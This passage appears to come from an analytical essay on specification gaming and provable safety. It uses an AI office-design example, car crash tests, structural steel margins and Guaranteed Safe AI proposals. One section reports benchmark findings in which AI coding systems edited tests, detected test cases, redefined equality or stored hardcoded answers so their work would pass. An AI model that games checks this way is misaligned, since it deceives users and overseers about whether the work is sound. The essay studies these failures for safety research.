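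The example also shows how a code limits the damage. The theorem applies only if an omitted attribute can fall low enough to be very bad, and each clause raises the minimum for one attribute. If the code sets adequate minimums for everything that could kill or injure people, the optimiser can still design a gloomy office but not a deadly one. For safety, covering the worst outcomes therefore matters more than covering most of what people want.

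Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to the set-up would help. The simplest is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. In the example, the AI would have to keep the 20 units of daylight and could save no more than the architects did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard in practice, because there are many omitted attributes and nobody has a list of them.

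People could instead review the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the AI off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because between two reviews the AI could drastically reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so switching it off at once gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources that raise the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in it then also benefit people.

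At 20 units of daylight, another unit is worth about 1.1, compared with 1 for a unit of savings, so people should ask for more daylight until it reaches 25, where the two are equal. The AI must also work slowly enough that people can change the proxy before the AI goes too far. If people combine both remedies, letting the AI trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while everything else stays fixed, the process reaches the best possible state. This result requires U to be concave and C convex, which roughly means diminishing returns and rising costs.

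These reviews work only if somebody knows what people care about most at each stage. For the office, they could take place between drafts, when mistakes are still easy to fix. But a reviewer who asks for more daylight after seeing a draft is making a judgement that precompilation was supposed to settle before the AI started.

### Cars that suit their tests

Car makers have designed against fixed tests for decades, with similar effects, although people rather than AI systems did most of the optimising. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Thirteen manufacturers changed the structures of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

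IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had a "good" rating on the driver's side. On the passenger's side, only one performed at that level, while three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side of the Toyota RAV4 than into the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

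Only some of the seven makers had strengthened just the tested side. The RAV4 and the Rogue visibly differed from one side to the other. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their results suggest hidden reinforcement on the driver's side. The other three performed about equally well on both sides. IIHS had encouraged makers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver. The choice was reasonable for each company, but buyers could easily have assumed that a "good" rating applied to the passenger as well.

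IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* concludes, based on the programme's driver-side test, that the ratings have helped in real crashes. But a fixed test like this can improve protection for the driver while leaving the front passenger unprotected.

Official fuel figures became less accurate in a similar way. Until 2017, European authorities measured fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions with a fixed laboratory driving cycle from the 1980s. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2017), a research group, compared official emissions with fuel records from everyday driving for about 1.1 million cars. It found that real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016.

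According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*, average official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. If real emissions were 9% higher than official ones at the start and still about 42% higher at the end, they fell by only 9%, from about 185 to 169 grams per kilometre.

Some of this growth may have had other causes, such as changes in traffic or air conditioning use. But a companion study of several markets by ICCT (2017) found that the gap grew fastest in the European Union, with smaller increases in the United States and Japan, which used different tests. This suggests the European test was part of the cause. Carmakers could widen the gap without breaking any rule. For example, the test cycle included long periods at a standstill, so a system that switches the engine off at red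 lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than on an open road.

### Spare strength that no clause requires

An optimiser would remove spare strength from buildings, among other things. Moynihan and Allwood (2014), in *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, examined the designs of 23 steel-framed buildings from British engineering firms, mainly schools, offices and housing. For each of 10,130 beams, they calculated a utilisation ratio, which compares what the beam has to withstand with the maximum the design standard allows. A ratio of 1 means the beam only just passes.

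The average ratio was 0.40. Heavier beams had higher ratios, so the average weighted by mass was 0.54. In a typical building, about 39% of beams had ratios of 0.2 or below, and 18% had ratios above 0.8. The true ratios are probably a little higher, because Moynihan and Allwood did not include floor vibration, which determined the size of some beams.

Beams seem to have unused capacity mainly because engineers repeat a few sizes across a building, which uses more steel but saves labour and reduces mix-ups on site. In a typical building, the five most common sizes accounted for 78% of the beams. Moynihan and Allwood calculate that designers could raise average utilisation, weighted by mass, to 0.90 and save 36% of the beam steel without reducing safety or performance in service. One of the 23 buildings they studied had already reached 0.90 under ordinary commercial conditions.

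They call the extra steel surplus that does not enhance safety. This is true in the sense that the beams would still meet the standard without it. However, the earlier column example, in which the reliability index β was about 3.8, shows how much the surplus could matter. Suppose that an engineer repeats a size from elsewhere in the building and the column is twice as strong as it needs to be. With the same relative scatter, its average strength is 360 tonnes with a standard deviation of 30, while the load is unchanged, so

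β = (360 − 100)/√(30² + 15²) ≈ 7.8.

The calculated probability of failure is about 8 in 100,000 for the weaker column and less than 1 in 100 trillion for the stronger one. The second figure isn't realistic, since mistakes and accidents are far more likely to bring down a column like that. But both columns pass the code, and an optimiser that minimises steel will always choose the weaker one.

A heavily used beam gains little from a lightly used one at the other end of the floor, so an average utilisation near one half doesn't make a whole building twice as strong as necessary. Still, an optimiser would increase the number of beams near the limit. Suppose a floor has 100 beams, each with an 8 in 100,000 chance of failing if it only just passes and almost none if it has plenty of spare strength. If the beams fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.15% with 18 beams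 at the limit and about 0.8% with all 100 there.

The surplus also protects against things the calculation leaves out, such as a tenant who fills an office with filing cabinets, or an engineer's mistake. Some mistakes probably did no harm because the beam was bigger than it needed to be. Good safety records therefore come partly from buildings with far more steel than the code requires. Those records are weaker evidence about buildings in which every beam only just passes, and nobody has much experience of such buildings.

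Engineers removed much of the written safety margin over more than a century. Moynihan and Allwood cite a history showing that British safety factors for steel fell from 4 in the 1880s to between 1.3 and 1.45 in the current European standard, as steel became more consistent and theory improved. That pace gave people time to notice problems. Design software could remove the unwritten margin from a large share of new buildings within a few years.

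### AI systems that pass the tests and miss the point

The best measurements of how current AI systems treat fixed requirements come from programming, where automated tests work much like the office's code checker. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an AI system could pass only by violating it. For example, the specification might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. They told the systems to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the two conflicted.

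OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks, which required repairing real software with many files. It passed only 2.9% of another set, which used simpler, self-contained problems. Some systems edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote software that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. On the more realistic tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one.

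The behaviour has persisted in later models. *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's own evaluations on impossible coding problems, and the website All Things How report these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate | Rate with an instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Instructions have a large effect but did not eliminate cheating: in ImpossibleBench, changing only the wording of the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of problems from 92% to 1%.

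Impossible tasks are artificial, because an honest system can only fail them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that have honest solutions, from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The researchers gave the AI system a full written specification and tests that checked each feature separately. They kept back a second set of tests that used those features together, as a real user would. These hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

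The systems passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the difference was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. One database program handled each type of query alone but failed when a query combined several. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a processor. OpenAI's Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher.

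Zhao and colleagues label the whole difference between the two scores "reward hacking", which seems too broad. They found few deliberate exploits, stronger models had smaller differences, and a system may fail the hidden tests because the task is hard. But a customer who looks only at the visible tests would approve the program either way.

Cursor, which sells programming tools, reports the opposite trend for a different kind of shortcut, the use of known fixes. It found this far more common among newer and more sophisticated models, though OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase. When Cursor used a stricter set-up that blocked access to known fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark fell from 91% to 82%. More capable systems may therefore be better both at the real task and at finding ways around it.

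An AI that designs offices could take similar shortcuts without any intention to deceive. If it can label the rooms in the building model, it can label meeting rooms as offices. In the earlier stair example, this reduces the calculated number of people in those rooms from 60 to 12 and allows the stair to be 365 mm narrower. The optimiser can find this shortcut by trying both labels and keeping the cheaper design, even if it has no concept of a meeting.

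A developer could prevent this by having people fix the labels first. ImpossibleBench includes a similar measure, making the tests read-only, which stopped systems from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. With the labels fixed, the office AI might make the official meeting rooms tiny and leave large open areas where meetings will obviously take place.

### Hidden and changing tests

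A developer can try to keep a test secret so that the designer can't tailor its work to it. Similarly, IIHS tests either the driver's or the passenger's side of a car's roof at random, so makers have to reinforce both, according to Kelsey Mays, writing for Cars.com. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks, because honest programmers use tests to find their mistakes.

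A building code can't be kept secret, because builders need to know the law. But a developer could give the AI the published code and withhold separate checks for the finished design, such as an evacuation simulation or a review by experienced architects. The AI would still have no model of people, since other software or human reviewers would account for how people behave.

A hidden check gives less protection if the developer keeps asking for new designs until one passes. Suppose the check catches 90% of bad designs and the AI submits 20 bad ones in a row. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. So when a design fails the hidden check, the developer should correct the rules and use a new hidden check for the next design.

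Adding the hidden checks to the visible rules does not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues gave their systems additional visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database, rose by 25 points for the compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks.

Tests can also change over time, and manufacturers can begin designing for the new ones. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars IIHS tested on the passenger's side in 2017 had a poor or marginal structure. The 2016 tests were of SUVs, so the results don't measure improvement directly. But The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) quotes an IIHS engineer who thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention, because many of the cars had airbags that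 seemed designed to do well in the new test.

Before Europe replaced its old driving cycle, ICCT (2016) expected the new test to halve the gap between laboratory and road results, but warned that it contained new loopholes and asked for tests on real roads as well. The International Code Council normally publishes new editions of its building codes only every three years, and in that time a widely used design AI could exploit the same loophole in thousands of buildings.

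### Wider margins and familiar designs

Drafters could require the spare strength that engineers used to provide by habit, for example by limiting the utilisation of any beam to 0.7. This would restore some protection against errors, but it would use steel that Moynihan and Allwood regard as waste. They want committees to consider the opposite, a minimum utilisation. The disagreement would be easier to settle if anyone knew how often surplus steel had saved a building, but such cases leave little evidence because the building does not fail.

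As with the Millennium Bridge, a margin doesn't make up for a missing clause. In the budget example, raising the required strength from 40 to 50 makes the structure safer but still allocates nothing to daylight. If the owner can't spend more than 90 in total, the increase also leaves less money for daylight.

Limiting the search would reduce the chance of finding a gap in the code. The AI that compares 100,000 schemes almost always ends up with a flawed one, but if it compared only 100, the chance of that would be about 1%. A short search also misses good designs. SpecBench gives some support for limiting the search, since longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores and sometimes widened it. But the systems already had sizeable gaps early in the search, so stopping sooner would not have produced sound programs.

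The developer could also keep the AI close to the designs that human architects would produce. One method, which AI safety researchers call quantilisation, is to rank those designs by the objective and pick one at random from the best tenth. If 1 in 1,000 of the architects' designs has a certain hidden flaw, at most 1 in 100 of the best tenth can have it, even if every flawed design is in that tenth. Picking the single best design has no such limit, because that design may be flawed.

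This method keeps the architects' habits without anyone having to list them. Most human designs for offices include daylight, so most of the best tenth probably will too, unless daylight is very expensive. But the method needs a large, accurate sample of human designs, which may itself contain information about people. It also gives up much of what a strong optimiser could offer, and it has no human designs to start from if nobody has built that kind of machine before.

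### Specifications that a design can fully satisfy

Minimising cost causes the damage in the budget example, so a developer could drop that objective and ask the AI for any office that meets the code and costs no more than 90. Each design would then either pass or fail the whole specification, and the AI would have no reason to keep searching once it found one that passes. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework, which requires a proof that a system meets a formal specification, can use pass-or-fail requirements like these.

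Such a bounded specification gives the AI less reason to strip out things the code omits, but it doesn't require the AI to provide them. After spending 40 on strength and 30 on escape, the AI may use the remaining 20 in any way or save it. If it divided the 20 at random between strength, escape, daylight and savings, daylight would get 5 on average, compared with the architects' 20. If it tried the cheapest designs first, it would stop at the first one that passed, which would have no daylight. The search method therefore matters even without an objective, and a bounded specification works better if the AI draws its candidates from designs like those of human architects. If half of those designs pass and the AI picks at random from the ones that do, any hidden flaw can be at most twice as common in its choices as in the architects' work.

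The cost cap also has to be high enough. With a cap of 70, only the design without daylight passes, so a tight cap has the same effect as telling the AI to minimise cost. Whoever sets the cap has to leave room for things the code doesn't mention, so they need a rough idea of what those things cost.

Bounded specifications suit some parts of the office better than others. Nobody benefits much from making a stair as cheap as possible, so setting a fixed budget for stairs loses little. But every additional square metre of floor area brings in rent for as long as the building stands. A developer who accepts "enough" floor area may lose to a competitor who asks for the maximum, and the competitor's building will also meet every clause of the code.

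ImpossibleBench also tested letting the AI systems flag a task for a person and stop, which would help when the specification is too tight. On the impossible repairs with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. For the office, the AI could likewise be allowed to report that it can find no design within the budget. The developer would then have to raise the budget or ask for a smaller building. Without that option, the AI has to keep searching, and exploiting a gap in the code may be the only way to pass.

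## What a proof of compliance does and does not establish

A proof would have stopped the AI system that passed SpecBench's visible tests with a stored table of answers, because a proof has to hold for every possible input. Similarly, software that tests the ceiling clause at a thousand points along the office's escape route could miss a low duct between two of them, whereas a proof that h(p) ≥ 2286 for every p in R covers every point.

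Some researchers want proofs about much more than ceilings. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that developers should build AGIs that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AGI. This is the most ambitious form of precompilation, since people would settle the requirements and a machine would prove that the system meets them.

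### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches, each with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI or its output meets the specification relative to the world model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

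P(x violates φ, according to M) ≤ δ,

where x is the output, φ the specification, M the world model and δ the accepted risk. A full proof is the case δ = 0. For the office, x is the design and φ is the translated code. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable risk, ideally through collective deliberation, much as a committee chose the target of about 7 in 100,000 for structural failure.

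"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, and argues that strong guarantees need at least Level 8. At Level 8, the verifier searches the possible cases and can report how much it has left uncovered. At Level 9, it gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

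People can rely on the proof without reading it, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written software can do the checking. An untrusted AI can therefore search for both the design and the proof, and the trusted checker can reject any mistakes. This is very attractive for the office, where the developer has chosen not to supervise the AI's reasoning.

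What the world model must contain depends on the clause. A proof about ceiling height needs only the geometry of the drawings. A proof about a column also needs the laws of mechanics and the properties of steel. If the clause requires safe escape, the world model has to cover fire, smoke and the people trying to get out. A proof that the office meets a purely prescriptive code can therefore leave people out, but about the stairs it establishes only that they are 2,280 mm wide. It doesn't establish that stairs of that width let people escape safely, which is a separate claim the drafters made when they wrote the clause.

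### Building codes on the specification scale

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would provide if developers could make it work. The examples below apply their scale to the office.

| Level | Specification | Example for the office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI draws whatever scores best |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | Architects look at the drawings and approve them |
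| 2 | A black-box AI interprets natural language | An LLM reads the fire code and rules on each design |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited, tractable properties | An engineer translates the ceiling and stair clauses |
| 4 | Formal logic uses neural networks for some human concepts | A network decides whether space around a boiler is "adequate" |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them | An LLM translates the clauses and engineers review every formula |
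| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of safe escape, including smoke and behaviour |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in all contexts | A code with no missing judgements |

A building code that engineers have translated by hand is mostly at Level 3. It can't easily go higher, because more than half of the requirements in the British healthcare documents could not become logical rules.

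A higher level is not always better for someone who wants to keep human models out of the AI. Level 4 offers more safety than Level 3 on this scale, but the network that recognises "adequate" space has learned how people use the word, so the specification contains a human model. Level 6 avoids the network only if people can write down what it would have learned.

At any level below 7, two designs can both have valid proofs and still differ in ways that matter. Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2023) describes a natural formal approach that treats every way of carrying out a specification as equivalent, and points out that people don't expect their instructions to work like that. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* makes a related point about the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that certain programs will not produce memory errors, though those programs might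 still do almost anything else.

### Avoiding catastrophe with fewer facts about people

One response is to stop trying to specify everything people want and specify only the absence of disaster. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, calls the central assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. (Dalrymple posts under the name davidad.) It concerns features of trajectories, where a trajectory is one possible course of events in the world model over a limited time. Each feature takes a value of zero or below. The hypothesis is that there exists a set of these features for which all of the following hold:

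- People can understand the features.
- If all the features are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Bringing them all to zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology that science can reach.

The set doesn't have to be small or capture human values, though a very large one would be hard to understand. davidad is looking for a property between everything that people would endorse on reflection and the requirement not to kill everyone, and he thinks the space between the two is vast. He is optimistic mainly because of work by Critch and Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. A rule that an AI must not break through such boundaries could forbid many kinds of harm without listing what people enjoy.

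Safety limits can work like this because they can be much cruder than descriptions of a good life. A concert hall manager can protect the audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without judging the music. Every office worker needs air with enough oxygen, but no single temperature suits them all. A drafter can add a margin to a safety limit, but can't do the same for comfort, because a room can be too warm as well as too cold.

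Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of narrow guarantees that should be comparatively easy, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its designers need a list of dangerous sequences, but they don't have to predict how customers will behave.

But the hypothesis concerns the survival of humanity, and a fire that kills forty office workers would not count against it. A version for buildings would have to cover much smaller disasters, and some of these, such as fires, depend heavily on how people behave.

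Specifying a boundary also requires some knowledge of what is inside it. Fresh air and the fumes from a new carpet both enter people's lungs, so the rule has to distinguish between them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. This knowledge is still far less than a model of what people think, and an AI would learn little about how to manipulate anyone from a table of toxic substances. A strict rule against crossing the body's boundary could also forbid helpful acts, such as surgery to remove a tumour.

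A commenter on davidad's post argues that an AI capable enough to find a plan that satisfies such a theorem may also find plans that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. The commenter adds that finding the plan may amount to building and aligning an AGI anyway, though the logical statement would still have some value.

davidad himself asks why anyone should trust a formal statement when people judge such statements badly, even at a few hundred lines. He replies that people's informal judgements are inconsistent too, and that writing down clear prohibitions in the form of laws seems to have helped greatly in reducing bad outcomes. He also points to Google's software, in which at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines. That shows that organisations can review formal text on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence that they would notice something missing, since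 users soon complain about a missing feature in software but may live for years with a missing safety rule.

He intends the approach as a stopgap and limits the top-level plan to perhaps some decades while researchers work on fuller solutions, but an office building may stand for longer than that.

### Why a proof of escape needs occupants

Suppose the developer wants more than a proof about stair width and asks for a proof that everyone on the fullest floor can get into the stair enclosure within 300 seconds, the time a fire engineer estimates smoke would take to make the floor deadly. The world model now has to include the occupants.

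Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to happen in many applications. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, partly because such a model would itself be an AGI. They propose a world model that allows each person a set of possible behaviours, rather than predicting exactly what each person will do. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours.

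A simple version works for the stairs. Suppose that everyone starts to leave within D seconds of the alarm, walks at v metres per second or faster, and is at most L metres from the stairs. While people are queuing, at least F people per second enter each metre of stair width. By time D + L/v, everyone has reached the stairs or already gone through. Any remaining queue of up to N people then clears within N/(F × w) seconds, where w is the total stair width. So for every behaviour in the set,

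escape time ≤ D + L/v + N/(F × w).

This is a real proof, and it doesn't depend on who leaves first or why anyone hesitates. The table uses invented figures to compare three sets of behaviours for 300 people and a longest walk of 45 m.

| Set of behaviours | D | v | F | Guaranteed time with 2.28 m of stairs | Width needed for 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 s | 1 m/s | 1 | 237 s | 1.54 m |
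| Wider | 120 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 | 473 s | 6.67 m |
| Widest | 300 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 | 653 s | No width is enough |

With the narrow set of actions, the code's stairs pass easily. The wider set includes people who finish a phone call before leaving and walk slowly, and the stairs then need to be nearly three times as wide as the code requires. The widest set lets someone stay at a desk until the smoke arrives, so no staircase can make the theorem true. A set of every physically possible action would even include someone lying down across the stair door.

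The developer can get a useful proof only by narrowing the set of occupant behaviours it covers, and must rely on facts about people to do so. For example, "nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a prediction about office workers. The verifier uses it to conclude that they will escape, so it is a human model by the definition used here.

However, this model is very small. It contains only three numbers, which a committee could supply in advance, as one did for the stair factor, and it would be useless for flattering an auditor. The proposal therefore reduces what the system has to know about people but doesn't eliminate it. It also states its assumptions explicitly, unlike the stair factor, so anyone who reads this theorem can object that 60 seconds is too short.

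Probabilities would help with the rare person who does something extreme. Suppose each of the 300 people has a 1% chance of waiting longer than a minute. If they act independently, the chance that nobody waits that long is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a specification that requires everyone to leave promptly would nearly always fail. But the chance that more than ten people wait is about 0.03%. The developer could accept that risk and arrange for fire wardens to fetch up to ten stragglers. However, independence is another claim about people, and it is doubtful because the whole floor may stay seated after three false alarms in a month.

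The commenter on davidad's post, who had discussed the plan with him, said that much of the plan depends on this choice of set. The set must be wide enough to include, for every harmful plan, a case that exposes it, yet narrow enough that some workable plan passes. The commenter thought that if such a set is possible, someone should be able to show this in a much smaller example, and said davidad agreed and had put this on his list of things to demonstrate.

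The design can also change what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars, which would invalidate earlier safety estimates. In the office, the figures for D, v and F probably came from buildings with fairly ordinary corridors. An optimiser that saves floor area could produce a 45 m route with nine turns and an unmarked door. The theorem would still give 237 seconds, but people would get lost. To account for this, the set of behaviours has to depend on the layout, which again requires predicting how people find their way.

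### What else has to be right

A proof removes one source of error, a mismatch between the specification and the design. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes what remains as the gap between the world and the specification, and side channels, which are routes of attack that the specification does not cover. The paper therefore recommends formal verification as one of several layers of defence, and says it is unfortunate that some position papers have presented it otherwise.

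A proof's trusted base is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what its readers think it means. For the proof of escape, this includes the translated requirement, the room labels, the three numbers about people, the estimate of when smoke arrives, the proof checker and the computer that runs it. It also includes the builder. If a contractor fits a narrower door than the design specifies, the proof is still correct for the design but doesn't apply to the finished building.

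In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in three formally verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, which suggests that the proofs had worked as intended. The bugs were in the trusted base. Most came from false assumptions where the verified software met unverified parts, such as the operating system, and the rest came from the specifications and verification tools.

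An attacker can also violate a proof's assumptions about hardware. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly reads certain memory cells until nearby bits flip. The software may be flawless, but the proof depends on memory keeping what the software stores in it. Omohundro concludes that engineers need to prove more, starting with chips that provably behave as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise describe a hierarchy of verified parts that begins with simple sensors and processors.

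For buildings, the level below code clauses is materials. An engineer in 1990 could have given a valid proof that a Californian steel frame met the 1988 clause on welded joints. A proof that started from the properties of the steel and the welds might have failed, and so revealed the problem with the joints, but only if its assumptions allowed for steel stronger than the specified minimum.

Adding lower levels to a proof is less helpful for finding mistakes in the statement to be proved. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The version Aristotle proved allowed the zeroth power, 1. The proof was correct, but it did not settle the much harder version that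 Erdős and three co-authors published in 1996, which excluded 1.

The recorded wording of Erdős problem 728 similarly allowed an easy answer that nobody had intended. People had to work out what the question should be before GPT-5.2 and Aristotle solved it in January 2026.

These statements were a few lines long and had expert readers who cared about the answer. The office AI would work from perhaps thousands of formulas, many of which nobody would reread after the first review. Its search would also favour mistakes that make the problem easier, because they let cheaper designs pass.

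### Leaving people out of the top-level specification

Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who writes the blog Structure and Guarantees, suggests making the trusted base smaller by leaving people out of the top-level specification entirely. He argues in *AI alignment at which abstraction level* that formal descriptions of people are particularly bad to include, because people are like an old program that nobody designed to be understood, and complicated specifications lead to complicated systems and proofs. If a specification has N concerns that can all interact with each other, the proof may have to deal with about N² cases, or 900 for 30 concerns.

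Chlipala's method comes from verifying whole computer systems. A compiler translates software into instructions for a chip, and each layer has its own specification. Suppose a program reads the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmer may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's developers treat it as a forbidden operation after which anything may happen. Chlipala explains in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that each layer can then have a valid proof even though the combination is unsafe. If engineers instead prove the whole stack together, the disagreement makes the proof fail. Once that proof succeeds, they need to trust only the specifications at the very top and bottom, and any errors left in the middle don't affect the result at the top. He and his collaborators have done this for the digital parts of an internet-connected light bulb.

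The office could have the same kind of hidden conflict. A proof about smoke might assume that the stair door is closed, while the proof of escape has 300 people passing through that door for more than two minutes. Each proof is valid on its own, but a joint proof would expose the conflict.

If engineers could write a joint proof that everyone gets out, starting from facts about fire and walking, the stair clause would become an intermediate step, and its uncertain origin would no longer matter. Precompilation instead takes the clause as given, so that the AI never needs those facts.

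Chlipala's method helps less with people than with compilers, because a building's top-level requirement is about whether people survive, and the facts at the bottom of the stack include how they move. The method removes from the trusted base only the middle layers, which can account for people through widths and heights alone.

He has a more ambitious idea, in which future AI systems build their own detailed models of people and prove that using these models serves some goal that doesn't mention people. The models would then be outside the trusted base. He concedes that people may not be clever enough to write such a goal. Even if they were, the plan would only keep people out of the specification. The system would still know a great deal about them, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

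### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics of provable safety doubt that the physical world is suitable for proofs. A proof works by deduction from a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of each weld in a frame or each occupant's health.

Omohundro replies that many disasters come from people ignoring rules they already know. Software engineers leave security holes open for decades, and manufacturers such as Boeing hand work to badly supervised suppliers. He thinks formal versions of the rules and formal "digital twins" of the systems could guarantee that people follow the rules. He adds that he has seen no other proposals for dealing with the problems real AI systems are likely to cause in the next few years.

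He seems right about many failures. Some of the welding at Northridge was poor, and a good record of each joint might have revealed it. His argument is much weaker for failures caused by missing rules. A digital twin of the Millennium Bridge would have contained the same mistaken assumption about walkers as the engineers' calculations.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the critics in more detail. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a guarantee covers n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The guarantee should then hold in reality with probability at least

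(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the office's model has a 1% chance of becoming wrong in any year, perhaps because a tenant doubles the number of desks, the formula gives about a 61% chance that it stays correct for 50 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 95%. The formula helps in deciding how often to check the assumptions, but the proof doesn't provide ε, so someone has to estimate how often tenants make such changes.

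They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but no person might be able to understand or audit the AI's model. The argument is also of little use to the office developer, who wants an AI that doesn't model people and so can't ask it for a model of the occupants.

Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit. Outsiders can then dispute them, and sensors can check some of them once the system is in use. A building manager could count the people on each floor and compare the total with the 300 assumed in the proof. The manager could also time fire drills, though these are only a rough guide to a real fire.

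### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

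Dalrymple, who then directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. He explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He thought the money would do more good in tools for specifying and checking systems.

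This decision matters for precompilation because general models know a lot about people. Dalrymple and colleagues had earlier suggested training a proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have less scope to seek power. The programme has kept the formal specification, but it now expects to use general models and rely on checking their work, which in effect gives up much of the limit on what the AI knows.

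Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the revised plan as of May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for specialised AI into the tools. It also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers know the rules of a computer system far better than those of a crowd. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Ammann lists scheduling construction projects as a possible later application, but this is still some way from designing a building that people can evacuate safely. Ink & Switch, in a notebook for the programme, likewise illustrates its modelling language with a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

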